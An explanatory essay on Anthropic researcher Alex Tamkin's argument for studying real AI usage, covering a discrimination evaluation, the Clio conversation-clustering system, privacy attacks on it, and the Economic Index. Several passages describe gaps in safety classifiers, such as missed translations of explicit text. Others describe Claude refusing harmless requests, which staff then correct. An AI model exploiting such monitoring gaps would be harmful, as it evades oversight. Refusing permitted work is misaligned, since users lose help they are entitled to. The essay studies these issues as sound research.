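# Alex Tamkin's case for studying how people really use AI

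## What does Alex Tamkin argue, and where has he said it?

Alex Tamkin is a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. He took his doctorate at Stanford University under Noah Goodman, and in 2023 he was one of three people on Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI systems affect their users and society. The other two were Deep Ganguli, who founded the team, and Esin Durmus, according to Hayden Field's profile of the team for The Verge, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025). Tamkin went on to co-lead Clio, a system that finds patterns in conversations with Claude without analysts reading them, and the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people use Claude for. Field reports that by December 2025 he had moved to Anthropic's alignment team to look for new ways to understand the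 company's models and make them safer. The move fits his other research, since the papers listed on his homepage include several on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He is still listed as the last of seven authors on an Economic Index report from January 2026, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues).

Developers mostly look for the harms of an AI system by imagining them in advance. Tamkin, like his former teammates, argues that developers should also study usage data, meaning records of what people ask a system to do and how it responds. He has not made this argument at length under his own name. The public record consists of one long video interview with three colleagues, short threads on X and Bluesky, some talks, and papers with many co-authors. Even Field's long article quotes him only on workload and lost sleep. So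 it takes some care to separate his own views from what his team or employer has published.

### A test for an imagined harm

Tamkin's own earlier work is a good example of top-down testing, the method he later wanted to supplement. In top-down testing, researchers choose a possible harm and then build a test for it. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) chose discrimination and tested whether a language model would treat people differently by age, race or gender if a bank, landlord or government office let it make decisions about them.

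They had no such decisions to study, so they invented some. They had a language model propose 96 topics on which an organisation might want a decision. For each topic, the model wrote a template paragraph about a person, with blanks for age, race and gender, ending in a yes-or-no question. The researchers read all 96 and removed the unsuitable ones, such as a question about whether to issue a weather warning, where "yes" doesn't benefit any particular person. The remaining 70 ranged from granting parole and approving an organ transplant to accepting a returned purchase, and in all of them "yes" was the favourable answer for the person described.

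Next the team filled in the blanks with every combination of nine ages (20 to 100), three genders and five racial or ethnic groups, which gave 135 versions of each template and 9,450 questions in all. In a second version of the test, they left race and gender unstated and gave the person a name associated with a particular group, as social scientists do when they send employers matched job applications.

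The researchers recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to "yes" as against "no", and converted it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Raw probabilities would hide some of the model's favouritism, because a person who already has a 95% chance of a "yes" can hardly gain more. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how far each characteristic moved the log odds from those of a 60-year-old white man, allowing the effect to vary between scenarios. They called the result the discrimination score. A score of zero means no difference on average, and a score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%.

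Without any special instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people over the white male baseline, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were much smaller when only a name hinted at them, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The general pattern held when the researchers reworded the questions as bullet points, in sloppy typing or in emotional language, though emotional language increased the bias. The researchers could reduce the bias fairly easily by adding a note that discrimination is illegal or by telling the model to ignore the demographic details. The average bias score then fell to about 0.15, and the model's decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

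Only the demographic details differ between versions of a question in a test like this, so any difference in the answers must come from them. The researchers can also look for discrimination in settings where nobody has yet deployed a model. But they cannot learn whether anyone uses Claude in this way, so a discrimination score can't be converted into a number of people refused a mortgage. Human raters gave the questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for being well written and sensible, but a sensible question may still be one that no loan officer ever types. The researchers warned that using a language model to write the scenarios might skew the range of applications they considered. They also noted that real users might supply whole résumés or medical records instead of a paragraph, and that they had measured the model's answers, not what a human decision-maker would do with them.

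Tamkin and his eight co-authors wrote that the "gold standard" would be to analyse a model's decisions in specific real applications. They gave three reasons for using hypothetical questions instead: partnerships with the organisations involved are expensive, studies of real people raise privacy and ethical problems, and many of the applications they were worried about did not exist yet. They offered their questions as a complement to real-world research. A year later, Tamkin was arguing for studying real-world use.

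### Starting from the conversations

Field writes that around the launch of Claude in March 2023, the Societal Impacts team relied on tests before release to anticipate how people would use it. Then thousands, and later millions, of people began using Claude in ways the team could not see. On 12 December 2024, Anthropic responded by announcing Clio, a system that sorts similar conversations into groups and shows analysts only a title, a summary and totals for each group. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Clio* (2024), describes the study of how people use AI as a matter of safety as much as sociology, because people do so many different things with a language model that it is hard to monitor.

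*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest statement of the reasoning. It has 21 authors, with Tamkin and the engineer Miles McCain as joint first authors, so it is a team statement. The team contrasts top-down approaches with what they call bottom-up discovery, in which analysts group real conversations and see which patterns appear, without a list of harms to look for. They accept benchmarks and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, but argue that these methods "can only test for issues we think to look for". The discrimination study has this limit. Its designers included age, race and gender but, as they acknowledged, left out religion, health and income.

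Tamkin discussed the project in a 47-minute video that Anthropic released the same day, "What do people use AI models for?". In his blog post *Clio*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) names the four speakers as Ganguli, Durmus, McCain and Tamkin. ZenML's written summary, *Building a Privacy-Preserving LLM Usage Analytics System (Clio)*, gives a better idea of who said what, but it misidentifies McCain as Miles Brundage, a different researcher who once wrote a paper with Tamkin.

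In ZenML's account, Durmus made the most direct criticism of the older method. She said the team had based its evaluations on assumptions about what might matter, with no evidence that the scenarios resembled real use, and that it wanted to fit them to what people were doing. The criticism applies closely to the discrimination study Tamkin led, but it was Durmus who made it. ZenML credits "Alex" with two other remarks. He said that before writing any code, the team went round the table asking what each of them was worried about, moving back and forth between ethical principles and technical fixes. He also called it "inspirational" to find people using Claude for research in fields such as quantum mechanics and biology. The second remark matters because a list of feared harms would never have led the team to look for good uses.

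Tamkin and colleagues write in the Clio paper that red teaming and other evaluations before release "remain crucial". They call observation after release an "essential complement" whose findings can shape the next round of tests. A speaker in the video, whom Willison does not name, gave an example. Staff look for groups of conversations in which Claude often refuses to help, and decide whether the refusals make sense. If they don't, Anthropic trains the model to refuse less, using new examples on those topics that it pays people to write or generates artificially. It does not train on users' conversations for this purpose.

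Clio's usage data does not supply the gold standard that Tamkin and his co-authors described in 2023. To detect discrimination, one has to change a person's race or age, hold everything else fixed and compare the decisions, whereas Clio only sorts what people have already asked. If Clio turned up a large group of conversations in which landlords asked Claude to choose between tenants, Anthropic would learn that the housing scenarios deserve attention, and roughly what the real questions look like. Someone would still have to run the controlled test to find out whether Claude's advice was fair.

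The Clio paper argues for both observation and testing, but it gives no rule for when a company should shift resources from testing to observation. ZenML's summary doesn't attribute a view on this to Tamkin either.

### Why anyone else should see the results

A company could accept all the arguments so far and still keep its findings private. There are several further arguments for making usage data public, and Tamkin's colleagues have often put them most plainly.

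One argument is that watching the few people who already hand a certain kind of task to AI gives some warning that many more may do so later. The abstract for Tamkin's May 2025 seminar (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025) presents the data behind the Economic Index as a way of "identifying leading indicators of future impact". It also acknowledges that the data describe a single platform, which is a serious limitation for a forecast because early users may be a poor guide to later ones. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that computing and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of the queries in the first Index, and pointed out that this could simply reflect Claude's popularity with programmers. Present use probably predicts changes in programming better than changes in nursing.

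Another part of the case is that knowing how people use AI would help society prepare for its effects. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, summed up this point to Axios: "Society needs information about what that is doing to the world." The closest statement under Tamkin's name is in the Clio paper, which says that the public should have this information in order to improve AI safety and develop better ways of governing the technology. The paper does not specify who would do what with the information. A regulator deciding which uses of AI to inspect first would benefit from knowing which ones are common, but it is less clear what an ordinary worker should do on learning that people in the same trade use Claude a good deal.

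Only AI providers can see directly what users do with their systems, as Axios observed, so outsiders who want to check a company's account of its own product start with almost nothing. Anthropic has partly addressed this. The Clio team published its prompts and settings so that other companies could build similar systems, and the Index team released its data. The company went further in August 2026, the month it renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". According to Anthropic's *enabling independent research*, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used the system to study questions of their own choosing in roughly 250,000 conversations. By contract, Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and details that might help people break its rules. This is more access than outsiders had in 2024, though the researchers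 still depended on Anthropic's tool and records.

The last strand of the case is that a company should publish what it finds even when the findings are unflattering. This is the strand ZenML most clearly attributes to Tamkin himself. In the video, he granted that publishing so much about Clio, misuse included, might look odd for a business. He explained this by pointing to Anthropic's status as a public benefit company, a legal form that commits a firm to a public purpose as well as to profit. The Clio paper notes that competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage data, which is a reason not to publish it. Ganguli has made the case for unflattering findings more bluntly, telling Field that his job is to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise.

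There is some evidence that they meant it. The Clio paper reported failures in Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the automatic filters that flag conversations likely to break its rules, and McCain told Field that he was "pretty surprised" at how open the team could be about them. But Field notes that the team's work is subject to Anthropic's approval. Outsiders can't know how many embarrassing findings, if any, Anthropic has held back.

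## How does Clio find uses and harms that nobody thought to test for?

Clio was Tamkin's idea, according to the list of contributions he and his colleagues published. He built the first prototype with Ganguli and led the experimental design and the writing. McCain built the version that can handle millions of conversations and ran most of the experiments. Outside researchers still mostly call the system Clio, although its official name has been Anthropic Insights since 24 August 2026.

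### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Dana, a bakery owner in Leeds, asks Claude why her website's order form keeps losing customers' phone numbers. She pastes in some code that still contains a real customer's details, and Claude finds the mistake on the third attempt.

Clio processes Dana's conversation only if it falls into a random sample. It first extracts several attributes, which the team calls facets. A simple program counts the messages. For attributes that take some judgement, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads the transcript and answers a fixed question, such as what task the user wants done. It is instructed to use no more than two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For Dana's conversation, it might omit the bakery's name, Leeds and the customer, and write: "The task is to fix an order form in a small business's web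 application."

Another model turns this summary into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Dana's vector is therefore close to those of other people with broken web forms, even if they described the problem quite differently or wrote in Japanese.

The *k*-means algorithm then divides the vectors into *k* clusters. It picks *k* centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. There can be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact values of *k* secret because a spammer could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

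Nobody listed broken web forms as a topic in advance, but Clio can only find patterns in what the analysts chose to ask about. If they had asked about the user's style of prompting instead of the task, Dana might have been grouped with people who write very short messages.

Clio now discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If only Dana had her problem, Clio would drop it here. For each remaining cluster, a larger model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, such as "Debug and repair forms in web applications".

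There may still be thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader categories, merges the duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. Each level has the same fraction of the clusters in the level below, which for *L* levels is (*n*_top/*n*_base)^(1/(*L*−1)). With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the fraction is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100. Dana's cluster would probably fall under "Web and mobile application development".

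In the last step, Claude rates each name and description for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify a person, 2 an organisation or small community, and 3 a group of a few thousand people. Clio removes anything that scores below 3.

The analyst then sees a map or tree of cluster names. Clicking on a cluster shows its description, its size and a breakdown by language or length, and the analyst can colour the map by measures such as how often Claude refused. Nothing on the screen can be traced to Dana. Running the whole process on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so Anthropic can easily afford to repeat it.

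### How accurate are the clusters?

To check Clio against known topics, the team had Claude write test conversations. They chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and Claude generated narrower topics, opening messages of varying length and tone, and the replies. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the topics. The researchers then supplied the 20 topic names and had Clio assign each cluster to one of them.

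Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the invented conversations worse.

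The 94% is a good result for sorting, but sorting conversations into 20 given topics is easier than discovering those topics. When Clio came up with the categories itself, most were sensible, but some were not much use. For example, it filed many questions about geopolitics under explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Claude also wrote the conversations it was sorting, which may have helped it.

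The checks on real conversations are more reassuring. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out part of a long conversation that covered several topics. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

These figures apply to topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing them for questions in which Claude has to judge its own behaviour or a user's mood. It also warns that cluster names can make harms sound worse than they are, partly because the instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. An alarming name gives an analyst a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how common or serious the behaviour is.

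### What a million conversations contained

The team ran Clio on one million random conversations that free and Pro users had with Claude.ai from 17 to 24 October 2024. Anthropic reported in its post announcing Clio that web and mobile application development made up over 10% of these conversations, education more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. The thousands of smaller clusters included dream interpretation, disaster preparedness, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry". In a separate sample of about 2.3 million conversations, the team found that people writing in Japanese or Chinese were more likely to discuss care for the elderly.

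Anyone could have guessed that programmers used Claude, but the share of conversations devoted to each use would have been much harder to guess. I doubt that many test designers would have thought of dream interpretation. Claude's advice on dreams may be fine, but a developer can't decide whether to test it without knowing that people ask for it.

### Which harms could a test have caught?

A spam network is the best example of a harm that no advance test of the model could have caught. In late September 2024, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic but from many different accounts. Each request was harmless on its own and broke none of Anthropic's rules. Staff looked into the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together to produce spam, and removed them. A test of whether Claude will suggest keywords would have shown that it does,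 as it should. A test that examines one conversation at a time cannot show a pattern across accounts, which is where the abuse lay. Simple text matching, such as a search for identical messages, would have missed several of the schemes that Clio found because of the formats they used.

The other safety findings are less clear-cut. They came from comparing Clio with Anthropic's safety classifiers on 500,000 conversations. Claude gave each conversation a "concern score" from 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Since these are averages over clusters, the two systems could disagree about many individual conversations.

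The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A test designed in advance could easily have caught the translation problem if someone had thought to take text that the classifiers flag, ask Claude to translate it, and check whether they flag that request too.

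The classifiers also made the opposite mistake, flagging harmless conversations. They flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal information, which also turns up in attempts to track or target someone. A careful tester could have foreseen this. They also flagged players of *Dungeons & Dragons*, a fantasy role-playing game, who were discussing their characters' combat statistics. A test could in principle have caught this, but a tester would be very unlikely to think of it.

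Either system could be wrong when they disagree. The team treated Claude's concern scores as the truth for this comparison because the scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on the 200 conversations that reviewers read. This is a small sample for judging half a million conversations, so staff still need to check each disagreement.

No test could have measured the correlation before release, because it depends on what users ask. Developers can measure a classifier's accuracy on labelled examples in advance, but only for the kinds of conversation those examples include.

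Anthropic also used Clio when it thought unexpected uses or harms were likely. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations even loosely related to American politics, Clio clustered them, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited and a tester could have predicted. The company used Clio the same way in October 2024, after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff used the results to refine their safety measures and act against some accounts, but they don't name any harm that the earlier tests had missed. Both cases show that Clio is useful for monitoring, but they are weak evidence that it finds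 uses or harms nobody expected.

### Who can see the conversations?

One objection to Clio is that people who tell Claude about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' plans never expected to become research material. Anthropic's privacy protections depend on why it is using Clio. On its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company promises that employees using Clio for research cannot access raw conversations. For safety work, it uses a version without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Designated members of the Trust and Safety team, which enforces Anthropic's rules, can then read conversations flagged as possible violations.

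So the spam network, Clio's most impressive discovery, came from the version with fewer protections. This was unavoidable, because Anthropic had to identify the accounts to remove them. But someone who objects to the safety version won't be reassured by the privacy of the research version. Who has access, and what they may do with it, matters more to that person. Anthropic restricts access to a few staff and limits how long it keeps data. At the time of the 2024 paper, it did not automatically penalise accounts based on a cluster, and Clio did not support analysis by geography. The team also consulted civil society organisations and made changes in response. All these safeguards depend on Anthropic following its own policies.

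The team tested the research version more directly by having a model rate 5,000 real conversations on the five-point privacy scale. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. After the summary step this fell to about 1.5%, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored 3 or below. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

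Some outside work supports this approach. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted users' words, planted strings leaked in 50 of 52 clusters. Setting a minimum cluster size of 25 and automatically removing anything that looked like an identifier cut this to zero, but also dropped 22 of the 54 clusters. Clio paraphrases, so the high leak rate is mainly a warning to people building cruder systems. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so the test would miss a description that makes someone recognisable without naming them.

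### An attack, and Anthropic's reply

Clio's own tests covered accidental leaks of private details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested deliberate attempts to extract them. They attacked a local copy of Clio, using synthetic medical conversations mixed with real conversations from a public dataset. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and tried to learn the target's disease.

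In the worst case, with Clio running on a family of open models called Qwen, the attacker learned the disease in 65% of the conversations and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the instructions, the figure was 17%. It fell to 2% when the researchers increased the data to 100,000 conversations, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. But those few answers were all correct, while an informed guess would have been right about half the time.

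The most worrying result is that the final privacy check missed all 163 cluster descriptions that gave away a disease, across the four families of models. It gave more than half of them a perfect 5, often on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. The check scores 98% on planted names and addresses, but it can still miss a combination of ordinary facts that points to one person.

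Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk but questioned whether the attack was feasible. Later, before publishing clusters from its work with outside researchers, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. Anthropic also considered whether an attacker could plant conversations, and judged that this was possible but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". The attacker wouldn't know when to act, the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic, and staff review the clusters before releasing them.

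Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit never tested their attack. They add that wider access for researchers creates new opportunities for attackers, since a dishonest researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know about a study in advance. I think they are right about the audit, because it involved reading finished clusters, while their attack tampers with the data beforehand. But Anthropic has a point that most users have little to fear, since an attacker must single them out, already know a good deal about them, and hope that their conversation lands in the sample. People with a determined enemy have the most reason to worry, and Clio can't guarantee that they are protected.

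### Can anyone guarantee privacy?

A guarantee is possible, at a price. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a counterpart to Clio at Google Research that satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what comes out. Take two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that differ only in whether they include Dana's conversation. An analysis *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

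Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including Dana can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.1, so the results reveal almost nothing about her. At ε = 10, that limit rises to about 22,000, so the guarantee is weak.

To meet this limit, Urania adds random noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts too. The model that writes the final description receives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts. The guarantee therefore holds even if a language model fails to remove someone's name, whereas Clio relies on its models to do this well.

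In a simple test for leaks, a detector used the summaries to guess whether the data included one sensitive conversation. It scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified Clio, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The gap is small, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated test might do better against either system. The CLIOPATRA attack gives stronger evidence that Urania leaks less. At ε = 25, a very loose privacy setting, the attacker was right only 15% to 51% of the time against Urania, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time against Urania.

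Urania's privacy protections make its summaries less detailed. At its loosest setting, the summaries covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the strictest, they covered under 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The ordinary system filed this under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The loss of detail is a serious drawback for finding harms that nobody has thought of, because a new harm is likely to be rare at first and may have no keyword on the list. Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than to each user, so it is weaker for someone who returns to the same illness in 50 chats.

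Google has nonetheless used the design. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a study of how people use AI to make and edit images, describes Urania as its method for analysing prompts privately. Google researchers have also tried to recover some of the lost detail. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) start from the questions analysts want answered, sort conversations into relevant categories, and release an artificial table with similar statistics. On a public dataset, this answered factual questions 12.7 percentage points more accurately than the best earlier private method. Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of *Urania*, *CLIOPATRA* and *SHIP*, so much of this work is independent of Anthropic but comes from a competitor with its own designs to promote.

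Analysts can use SHIP to discover new categories within a question, such as a symptom nobody listed. But they have to choose their questions first, and the more precise those questions are, the closer the analysts come to the top-down testing that Clio was meant to supplement.

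## How does the Economic Index turn conversations into evidence about work?

Clio could show Anthropic that people asked Claude for help with broken web forms, but not which jobs that kind of help might change. The Anthropic Economic Index was an attempt to connect such uses to jobs. Its founding paper, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), credits Tamkin with proposing the idea and leading the design of the methods, and Kunal Handa with leading the experiments. Others at Anthropic had similar ideas, so Tamkin's argument for studying real use can't fully explain the project. Ganguli told Field that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, once messaged him to suggest that the team study AI's economic effects, not realising that it was already discussing how to do so.

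Handa and colleagues justify the Index by saying that people were speculating a great deal about AI and work with little systematic evidence. Economists had predicted which jobs AI could affect by comparing its abilities with job descriptions, but this shows only what AI might do. Their experiments each covered one kind of work, such as customer service, and their occasional surveys depended on what workers reported about themselves. None of these methods can track actual use as the models improve, whereas Anthropic's own records can.

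### From a conversation to an occupation

The team took one million conversations that free and Pro users had with Claude.ai between 16 and 23 December 2024. A small model first classified each conversation by whether it might involve an occupational task. Claude then looked for the closest match in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks each involves.

O*NET has 19,530 tasks, too many for Claude to read at once. The team used Clio's grouping method to arrange them in a tree, with 12 broad groups at the top, 474 narrower ones below them and the tasks at the bottom. For each conversation, Claude chose a broad group, then a narrower group within it, then a task.

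The Index would probably match the conversation of Dana, the baker with the faulty order form, to a task such as correcting errors in computer programs. If O*NET lists that task under four occupations, each gets a quarter of her conversation. Adding up these fractions gives a total for each occupation. The team ignored any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. Dana's conversation counts towards programming even though she is a baker, because the Index measures which jobs' tasks people bring to Claude, not which jobs they have.

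Claude also sorted the conversations into five patterns, which the team grouped as automation (handing a task to the AI) or augmentation (working through it with the AI).

| Pattern | Example | Approximate share | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Reformat this document | 28% | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Here is the next error message from my program | 15% | Automation |
| Task iteration | Good draft, now add some figures | 31% | Augmentation |
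| Learning | Explain how neural networks work | 23% | Augmentation |
| Validation | Check the query I wrote | 3% | Augmentation |

The Economic Index classifies 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. The team notes that the true share of augmentation may be higher, because people can rework Claude's answers after they leave the chat.

### What the first count found

Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of use but employ only 3.4% of American workers. Arts, design and media came second at 10.3%, probably because many people want help with writing and marketing. Office and administrative work made up about 8% of use, less than its 12% share of employment, which is surprising for work that consists largely of forms and documents. Jobs that depend on physical labour hardly appeared.

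The team also counted how many of each occupation's tasks appeared in the conversations. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. They used it for at least half the tasks in only 11% of occupations, and for at least three-quarters in 4%. For physical therapists, 25% of tasks appeared, with conversations about research and patient education but none about hands-on treatment. Handa and colleagues conclude that people were using AI for parts of jobs rather than whole jobs.

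Some of these findings contradicted earlier forecasts. The economist Michael Webb had predicted that AI would most affect jobs around the 90th percentile of wages. Claude use peaked at lower wages, among programmers and other fairly well-paid workers, and was low for both waiters and anaesthetists. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had predicted that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of American workers. Handa and colleagues compare this with their finding that 57% of occupations already used Claude for at least a tenth of their tasks. The comparison is loose because the forecast is a share of workers, while the finding is a share of occupations, regardless of how many people work in each.

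To check the matching, staff read 150 conversations that users had sent feedback on, since Anthropic's privacy policy allows researchers to read those. They accepted Claude's choice of broad group in 95.3% of cases, its narrower group in 91.3% and its exact task in 86%. They also agreed with its choice among the five patterns in 90.7%. With only 150 conversations, the margin of error on the 86% is nearly six points either way, and people who send feedback may not be typical users.

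The economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell discussed the paper in *Claude Just Refereed the Anthropic Economic Index*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors. Benzell thought 150 checks were too few when a task counts as in use after 15 conversations. His concern is reasonable for rare tasks. If Claude put 14% of a million conversations under the wrong task, there would be up to 140,000 errors, or about seven for every task in O*NET. Errors tend to fall on tasks that resemble common ones, so some tasks were probably counted as in use by mistake. The figures for how many of an occupation's tasks involve AI are therefore less reliable than the 37.2% for computing. Fradkin doubted that Claude often misclassifies programming conversations.

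### Is it work, and is it automation?

Benzell's larger complaint was about the word "economic". One of the paper's examples is a person whose game keeps crashing on a computer with eight gigabytes of memory. The Index matches this to the task of modifying software, and so to a computing occupation, but Benzell saw only someone trying to play a game.

Handa and colleagues acknowledged that many users are not professionals in the field their conversations are matched to. Even after the screening step, 23% of conversations were not for work. They kept these in because someone who plans a diet with Claude might otherwise have paid a dietitian to do it. That is reasonable for studying how AI might affect dietitians, but it makes the totals harder to interpret, because a rising share for dietetics could mean that dietitians are using Claude more or that their clients are.

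Benzell also objected to calling 43% of use "automation". He argued that the word should mean a change that reduces demand for labour, which nobody can see in a chat. His example was the cotton gin, which took over the slow job of removing seeds but made American cotton so competitive that demand for enslaved workers rose enormously. Fradkin added that task iteration looked a lot like a feedback loop. Anthropic's June 2026 report supports him. Its example of a feedback loop is someone asking Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual, which the original paper would seem to class as task iteration.

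Still, the distinction between automation and augmentation seems meaningful. Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) used Anthropic's data to study falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. They found this decline in occupations with a lot of automated use, but not in those with a lot of augmented use. This doesn't prove that automation caused the decline, but it would be surprising if the labels were arbitrary.

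### Tamkin takes the Index to economists

Tamkin presented the paper at three public events in the spring of 2025. On 19 March he gave the opening remarks at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, and Jason Owen-Smith, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, responded. According to the summary in AEI's *AI and Jobs* (2025), the panel discussed the tasks employees were augmenting with AI and the difficulty of identifying which skills help people adopt it. They also took questions about the Index's methods and debated whether using AI makes work more satisfying. The summary does not attribute particular views to Tamkin or Owen-Smith.

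On 15 April Tamkin spoke at the University of Chicago alongside the economist Anders Humlum, according to the programme in BFI's *AI, the Economy, and Public Policy* (2025). Humlum had studied the same question by surveying workers. His survey with Emilie Vestergaard, which the Index paper cites, found that half of the workers in exposed Danish occupations had used ChatGPT. Unlike Anthropic's records, a survey can include people who never use AI. Tamkin's Stanford talk on 19 May had the same title and abstract as the paper.

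### More countries, and businesses too

Fradkin and Benzell also objected that the Index covered only Claude. People might go to Claude for code and elsewhere for pictures, and the first count left out business customers. Fradkin would have preferred a representative sample of people's use across all the main AI systems, though he doubted anyone would collect one. Handa and colleagues had called their results an "imperfect snapshot" and hoped other companies would share data.

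In September 2025, Appel and colleagues, with Tamkin as one of three lead authors, widened Anthropic's sample to include businesses that connect Claude to their own software, and added a breakdown by country. To compare countries, they divided each one's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to population. Singapore scored about 4.6 and India about 0.27. Richer countries generally used Claude more. People in poorer countries tended to use it in more automated ways, even after the team allowed for differences in their tasks.

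Anthropic reported that about 77% of business use followed an automated pattern, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Some of this gap comes from the product rather than the kind of work, because a company that builds Claude into its software usually wants it to finish a job without anyone typing replies. Individuals were also delegating more, and the share of their conversations that simply handed over a task had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. By adding the new data, Anthropic addressed the complaint that businesses were missing, but it still had no data on people who prefer a competitor's model.

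### From conversations to minutes

The Index also counted a five-minute question and a week's project as one conversation each. Fradkin pointed out that a single medical question might be worth more to him than everything else he had asked Claude. Shares of conversations can also differ from shares of working time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that, in a study of scientific research, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time.

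In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, tried to measure the size of tasks. They took 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and asked Claude to estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work in each one without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent doing it with Claude. Claude's estimates averaged about 1.4 hours without AI and a time saving of about 80%. The savings varied widely. Claude estimated that users finished 4.5-hour curriculum-planning tasks in 11 minutes, but that checking diagnostic images went only 20% faster.

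To estimate the effect on the whole American economy, Tamkin and McCrory combined these savings roughly as follows:

yearly growth ≈ (1/10) × Σ *w* × *s* × ln(*T*_without / *T*_with)

The sum runs over every task in every occupation. *w* is the occupation's share of all US wages, *s* is the share of the occupation's working time spent on the task, and the two *T*s are the times the task takes without and with AI. Tasks that did not appear in the sample count as zero. The result was 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, enough to double the average rate since 2019. Software developers accounted for 19% of the gain.

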